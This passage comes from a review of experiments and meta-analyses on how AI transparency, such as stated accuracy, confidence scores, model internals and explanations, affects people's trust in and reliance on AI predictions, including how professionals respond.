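Explanations did not make people more likely to rely on wrong verdicts either. Overall, people relied on 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Warren and colleagues think this was because everyone could check the evidence. People opened all the documents 83% of the time in the group without explanations, but only 55% and 57% of the time in the two groups with them, so explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect of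 explanations on reliance, but the study could have missed a small one.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when people had an explanation but could not see the source. In their experiment, 162 people from Prolific checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

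| Information provided | Answers accepted | Correct judgments | Time per answer | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 46 seconds | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33 seconds | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25 seconds | 5.4 |

The differences in correct judgments could be due to chance, but the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, these averages imply that people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers with the full article, 19% with the three paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. People with the explanation also accepted nearly all the right answers, which made up for most of the wrong ones they accepted. If more of the answers had been wrong, this group would have done much worse than the others.

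Participants had a particular reason to believe these explanations, because the instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had prompted the language model to justify the answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes pointed out the error instead. The result shows how misleading a supposed check can be, but people might be more careful with an explanation that they know is only a defense of the answer.

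In both experiments, people were fairly good at rejecting wrong answers when they could read the source. But Warren and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with links to outside websites, people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches the claims in a chatbot's answers about research papers with supporting evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model than when they used an ordinary interface (a difference of 0.44 standard deviations), but they did not rely on the model significantly less. Some made few edits because they were short of time, which may have hidden a change in behavior.

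### Internals and stated accuracy

None of these experiments showed laypeople a language model's internals. Steyvers and colleagues used the model's internal probabilities but hid them from participants. The fact-checkers saw a score calculated from such probabilities, but it indicated how certain the model was, not how it had reached its verdict. The hiring managers read an account of the model's reasoning, not its internals, so the higher agreement in their experiment does not contradict the apartment experiments.

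The experiments also did not compare groups that had read different accuracy figures for a language model, so it is unclear whether a high stated accuracy would raise trust, as it did in the speed-dating experiments, or whether people would assume that a figure for one subject holds for another. There is better evidence about observed accuracy. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback led people to favor a helpful language model over an unhelpful one.

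Another open question is whether people can learn to correct for a chatbot's misleading wording, as they did for inflated numerical scores in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment. A phrase like "I'm fairly sure" may be harder to correct for because it has no exact value to compare with how often the answers are right.

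## Why results differ between forms of transparency

Accuracy figures, confidence scores and model internals may affect trust differently because they give people different information. But researchers have also tested them with different tasks, procedures and measures of trust, which could produce different results even if all forms of transparency worked the same way. Designers can choose a form for its effect on trust if the results depend mainly on the information, but if they depend mainly on study design, a finding about confidence scores may not hold even for confidence scores on another task.

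### What each form should do

Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a user who knows nothing about it assumes 65%. Reading the true figure should raise the user's belief in every prediction by 10 percentage points, or lower it by 10 points if the user had assumed 85%. In both cases, the user should end up believing that each prediction is 75% likely to be right, so stated accuracy can change the level of trust but not trust calibration. Observed accuracy should work similarly, although feedback often shows people their own score too.

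Calibrated confidence scores differ between predictions, but their average equals the AI's accuracy. For example, half of this AI's scores might be 90% and half 60%:

average score = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

A user who already knows a model's accuracy should believe some predictions more and others less after seeing its confidence scores. This should improve trust calibration without changing how much the user believes the predictions on average.

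Calibrated confidence scores can make a user follow one AI less often and another more often. Suppose a user who disagrees with the AI switches to its answer only if they think it is at least 70% likely to be right. If they know only that the AI is 75% accurate, they switch every time they disagree. If they also see its scores, and some are 90% while the rest are below 70%, they switch only when the score is 90%. Now suppose the AI is 65% accurate, with half its scores at 80% and half at 50%. The same user would never switch if they knew only the accuracy, but if they saw the scores, they would switch whenever the score was 80%.

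A list of coefficients shows how an AI works but not how well it works, so users have to judge its performance from their own knowledge of the subject. Their trust should rise if the formula looks sensible and fall if it looks odd. Their trust calibration should improve only if they can see where the formula will go wrong. A prediction explanation requires the same kind of judgment about a single case.

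| Form | Expected effect on level of trust | Expected effect on trust calibration | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy | Up or down, depending on what people had assumed | None | Figures of 90% or more made people follow the model more; lower ones usually had little effect |
| Observed accuracy | Up or down, depending on what people had assumed | None | People followed a model more after it had scored well, with a similar pattern whether it was right or wrong |
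| Calibrated confidence | Little change in average belief | Better | Better in the income experiment, where people also switched more often overall |
| Model internals | Up if the formula looks sensible, down if it looks odd | Better only if people can spot its flaws | Small changes in both directions; people often corrected a serious mistake less well |
| Prediction explanation | Up if the reasons look sensible, down if they look odd | Better only if people can check the reasons | No detectable effect in the income experiment; in the deception experiment, people followed the model more but hardly more selectively |

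Several results do not fit this explanation, although the broad pattern does. Coefficients that give a person no useful information should make no difference, but in three of the four apartment experiments, people who saw them were worse at correcting the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment. The randomly highlighted words in Lai and Tan's deception experiment carried no information about the model, but still led people to accept more of its predictions. In the same study, even a stated accuracy of 50% raised trust. Some people seem to treat any information about an AI as a reason to trust it.

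### Testing the information explanation

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) varied two forms of transparency on one task. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. An automated aid recommended the better vehicle 75% of the time, and the students learned after each mission whether the aid had been right.

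On half of the missions, the students also saw a prediction explanation that showed the aid's actual calculation of its scores for the two vehicles, including which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. About half of the students also saw on every mission whether the aid was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time).

| Missions | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
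|---|---|---|
| Calculation hidden | 86% | 72% |
| Calculation shown | 91% | 73% |
| Aid "somewhat" confident | 87% | 74% |
| Aid "highly" confident | 91% | 64% |

As the information explanation predicts, the confidence labels led students to follow the aid more on missions where it was highly confident and less on the others. The two labels were equally common, so these changes balanced out, and students who saw labels did not differ detectably from the rest in overall accuracy, acceptance or self-reported trust. Looking only at those averages would make it seem that the students had ignored the labels.

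Seeing the calculation raised self-reported trust slightly, from 2.41 to 2.60 on a five-point scale, and helped the students accept more correct recommendations. It did not help them reject more incorrect ones, although the mistakes were visible on the screen. For example, if the aid had overlooked the rain, its chart had no rain symbol. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people do not always study such displays closely enough to check the advice.

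According to *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, an experiment by Hussein and colleagues found that people relied on a simulated swarm of drones more when their trust came mainly from its reliability than when it came from transparency about how it worked. Trust based on transparency led to more correct rejections. This fits the expectation that evidence of performance mainly changes how much people follow an AI, while information about its workings can help them decide when not to follow it.

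Whether people can check an explanation depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested the same kinds of disclosure on visual patterns with a missing piece and on logic questions from a law school admission test. In both experiments, the AI was right on six of ten questions, and each group had 20 people. One group saw an explanation written by a language model, and another saw the AI's probability for each possible answer.

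| Disclosure | Visual patterns: right answers accepted | Visual patterns: wrong answers corrected | Logic questions: right answers accepted | Logic questions: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, people who saw explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 47.0% for those who saw probabilities and 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's prediction. The differences on the visual patterns could be due to chance. A likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that a reader can follow a written argument step by step, while a written description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture. But the AI models also differed between the experiments, and on the visual patterns the two groups saw predictions from different models, so the task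 may not be the only cause.

### Differences in skill, order and feedback

The results on logic questions and visual patterns show that the same form of transparency can have different effects. Much of the difference may also come from parts of the study design other than what participants were told about the model.

Results differ partly because people's skill relative to the AI differs. In the deception experiment, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. If their mistakes are independent, the AI is right in about 87% of disagreements, so a disclosure that makes people switch to the AI's answer in ten more disagreements will correct about nine answers and spoil about one. In the income experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time and people 65%. On the same assumption, the AI is right in only 62% of disagreements, and ten more switches correct about six answers and spoil about four.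 The same increase in trust therefore improves decisions much more in the first experiment than in the second. This explains differences in accuracy, but not why a disclosure raised trust in one experiment and not in another.

Experiments also differ in whether people answer before they see the AI's prediction. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters. In the study, 300 people from Prolific imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted which of 15 students would drop out. An AI also predicted each student's outcome and was right about 11 of them. Some participants saw the AI's prediction at once, and others had to answer first. Some in each group also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction.

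These explanations raised self-reported trust only among people who had answered the question themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Answering first also increased over-reliance on the AI in this task, although it had reduced over-reliance in an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Spillner and colleagues. Most experiments ask people to answer first, but chatbot users usually see the AI's answer without having committed to one of their own. Explanations might therefore not raise chatbot users' trust, even if they do so in experiments.

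Seeing the model's coefficients did no harm in the one apartment experiment where people made their estimates before learning that there was a model. Answering first may also explain this result.

Results also depend on whether people get feedback. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, stated accuracy had much less effect once people had seen the model's score. Experiments without feedback can therefore overstate how much stated accuracy matters to people who use an AI regularly and learn how its predictions turn out. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), only 10 of 74 studies of people working with AI gave them feedback on outcomes, and none varied feedback experimentally.

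### Why belief, self-report and behavior can disagree

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people switch to the AI's answer only when their belief in it passes a threshold. If so, a disclosure can raise belief without changing behavior, and whether behavior changes depends on how strong the belief was beforehand.

Suppose someone switches to the AI's answer only if they think it is at least 70% likely to be right. If a disclosure raises their estimate from 55% to 62%, they keep their own answer. If it raises the estimate from 66% to 73%, they switch. If it raises the estimate from 80% to 87%, it doesn't change their decision, because they would have switched anyway.

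On a yes-or-no question, people who cared only about accuracy would switch to the AI's answer whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right. Someone who puts that likelihood at 62%, for example, must think their own conflicting answer is only 38% likely to be right. A threshold of 70% may mean that people want a stronger reason to abandon their own judgment, especially if they feel responsible for the decision or were sure of their first answer. In the visual-pattern task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of initial confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

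Thresholds cannot explain every case where belief changes and behavior does not, because people differ in how much convincing they need. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 50% and 90%, raising everyone's belief from 55% to 62% would take 7 in 40 people (17.5%) past theirs, which a large experiment would easily detect. The switch fraction stayed the same in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, so either few people were close to their thresholds or the belief ratings rose for some other reason, such as anchoring on the confidence score.

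Thresholds also can't explain why showing coefficients had so little effect in the apartment experiments. Participants gave numerical estimates, so they could move slightly toward the model's price if they believed it slightly more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues would have detected such small shifts in the weight of advice if they were consistent across the group.

Self-reported trust can differ from both belief and behavior. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between an AI's trustworthiness, people's trust in it and their trusting behavior. People may not trust an AI that deserves it, or may trust an AI without following it. Spillner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between self-reported trust and how often people agreed with the AI.

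Ratings can also change when a disclosure doesn't improve decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people's average confidence in their own answers rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw an explanation after the AI's prediction, but their accuracy did not improve. If the researchers had collected only ratings, the explanations would have looked helpful.

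How often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer does not show whether their mistakes come from following it or from ignoring it. One kind of mistake can be much more common than the other. In an experiment by Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner (*Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*), people made up to six times more mistakes by following wrong predictions than by ignoring right ones.

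### What each explanation accounts for

The two explanations account for different results:

| Difference in results | Does the information explain it? | Does the study design explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy affects trust in all predictions, while confidence affects which ones people trust | Yes | No; both patterns appeared in speed-dating, income and vehicle tasks with very different procedures |
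| High stated accuracy made people follow a model more, while coefficients did not do so consistently | Yes | Partly; the tasks and measures also differed |
| Confidence scores changed switching in the income experiment but not in Rechkemmer and Yin's | No; the form was the same | Possibly, through the range of scores each person saw or the wording |
| Coefficients made people worse at correcting a mistake in some apartment experiments but not in another | No; the form was the same | Probably; people had made their own estimates before they knew about the model |
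| Explanations improved accuracy in the deception experiment but not detectably in the income experiment | Partly; the explanations differed | Yes; the deception model was much better than the participants, and the groups were larger |
| Randomly highlighted words made people accept more predictions | No | No |

The information in a disclosure is better than the study design at predicting the kind of effect it will have, such as whether it changes trust in all predictions or only in some. The study design has more influence on the size of the effect and on whether an experiment detects it. Neither explains why a chart or a percentage can persuade people even when it contains no useful information, so that effect needs a separate explanation.

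### Reviews and pooled analyses

In their review *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) argue that transparency should mean more than explaining an algorithm. They suggest that telling users about an AI's confidence and performance "may ultimately prove more useful" than explanations. They see the goal as vigilance, a midpoint between refusing to use an AI and accepting whatever it recommends.

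The experiments support this argument more strongly for accuracy than for confidence. Showing a model's accuracy has generally affected behavior more than showing internals or explanations. Confidence scores can help people choose which predictions to follow, but they have seldom made final decisions much more accurate. On the logic questions, explanations were clearly more useful than probabilities.

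The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 68 comparisons, from experiments with 7,706 participants, between people who saw an AI's predictions with an explanation and people who had the AI's help without one. The explanations improved accuracy by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this would be a gain of about 1 point.

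Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants afterwards. The average effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, and the smaller effect could be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average was 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero.

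Half of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance (*I*² = 50%). The type of explanation did not account for these differences. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed which inputs mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the gaps between these averages could be due to chance.

Haag's analysis measures accuracy, not trust, so it cannot show whether explanations made people follow the AI more. It also provides little evidence on how explanations compare with other forms of transparency, because the comparison group without explanations combined people who saw confidence scores with people who saw only predictions. Haag also put explanations of single predictions in the same category as overviews of a whole model.

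The best evidence for a general benefit comes from research on automation such as cockpit aids and vehicle control. Sargent and colleagues pooled 89 experiments and found that transparency reduced errors and improved speed, trust and effective reliance, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. A benefit across so many experiments and several outcomes is unlikely to come from one unusual task. They also found signs that transparency could increase over-reliance when the system was wrong. However, Rajabiyazdi pooled a smaller set of ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

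The main objection to treating transparency as having one general effect is that an average across different kinds of disclosure may not describe any of them. If showing accuracy figures raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations in half of the studies and showing coefficients lowered it by 0.3 in the other half, the average would be zero even though every study found an effect. A positive average could come from a few disclosures that raise trust and many that do nothing.

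Results are especially hard to interpret in automation research because of how the field defines transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a prominent model with three levels. The lowest level shows what the automation is trying to do, the next adds its reasoning, and the highest adds the projected outcome of following its advice, which overlaps with confidence information. When researchers compare the lowest level with the highest, they change several kinds of information at once and cannot tell which one helped.

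The objection is weaker against Haag's result. When Haag removed five outlying estimates, the average barely changed (0.10), and the share of variation that reflected real differences between studies fell from 50% to 15%. Removing outliers naturally makes results look more alike, but much more of the variation would have remained if large benefits and large harms had been common. Most explanations seem to have neither raised nor lowered accuracy much.

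Transparency can also raise and lower the same person's trust at the same time, so a study that measures only the overall change could find no effect. *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust* found that perceived transparency raised employees' trust by making the AI seem more effective and lowered it by making them uncomfortable.

The information explanation sometimes predicts no average effect on trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 experiments, not limited to AI, that compared people who were told about uncertainty with people who were not. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies found none individually. People may use uncertainty to decide which claims to believe without changing how much they trust the source. But the result would be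 the same if they had ignored the uncertainty, so it does not show that they used it well.

### How far the results apply to professionals

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people doing an unfamiliar task for less than an hour. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants were laypeople or crowd workers, and in 45% the task did not match their expertise. About a third of the experiments used a simulated AI. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, studies of people working with AI typically last one session, with a median of 30 trials.

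Experiments with laypeople are a poor guide to how experts would use a model's internals, because the value of seeing internals depends on what the user knows. This problem affects findings about accuracy less, because an accuracy figure gives doctors and crowd workers the same information. It describes the model's predictions as a whole and does not identify the wrong ones.

The stakes also affect results. Participants in these experiments risked little, but a professional who makes a wrong decision may face a lawsuit or harm a patient. Raees and Papangelis note that people are less likely to over-rely on an AI when a right answer is clearly worth the effort, for example when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email. People in higher-stakes jobs might therefore check explanations that crowd workers only glance at, and might demand more certainty before giving up their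 own judgment.

The few studies of professionals give some support to the information explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which McGuirl and Sarter tested an aid that advised pilots about ice forming on their aircraft. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others also saw a graph of its current confidence. Those who saw the graph were less likely to accept the aid's advice when it was wrong. We would expect this if people use overall accuracy to judge how much to trust an aid and current confidence to judge when to trust it.

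Many of the pilots rejected all advice with low confidence. This rule worked well because only 25% of such advice was right, but it also made them reject that 25%. In the vehicle experiment, 60% of the advice with low confidence was right, so the same rule would have made the students reject many good recommendations. Professionals, like laypeople, may respond sensibly to one system's confidence scores and then do worse with another system whose scores mean something different.

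Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency has also generally improved performance in studies of experts in nuclear plant control and ship navigation. But these experts were often supervising an automated system and stepping in when necessary, not deciding whether to accept a recommendation, so a display that helps an operator notice a fault may not help a doctor judge an AI's diagnosis.

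Evidence from medicine is harder to interpret. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, clinicians overrode 49.3% of a language model's diagnoses at a moderate level of transparency and 14.9% at the highest level, each out of more than 3,300 cases. Transparency may not explain this large difference, because the language model set the level, based partly on how much supporting data the patient's records contained. Diagnoses at the highest level were probably more clear-cut, and the clinicians might have accepted most of them without any explanation. Only random assignment could separate the effect of transparency from the effect of easier cases.

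Researchers can randomly assign clinicians to different conditions, though most studies that do so are small or ask a narrower question. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment with veterinary radiologists who received an AI's recommendation and a confidence score. Those who had to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation agreed with it less often. Since both groups had the same kind of information about the AI, the difference came from the procedure. A hospital that adds confidence scores to a diagnostic tool would therefore also have to decide when doctors see them.
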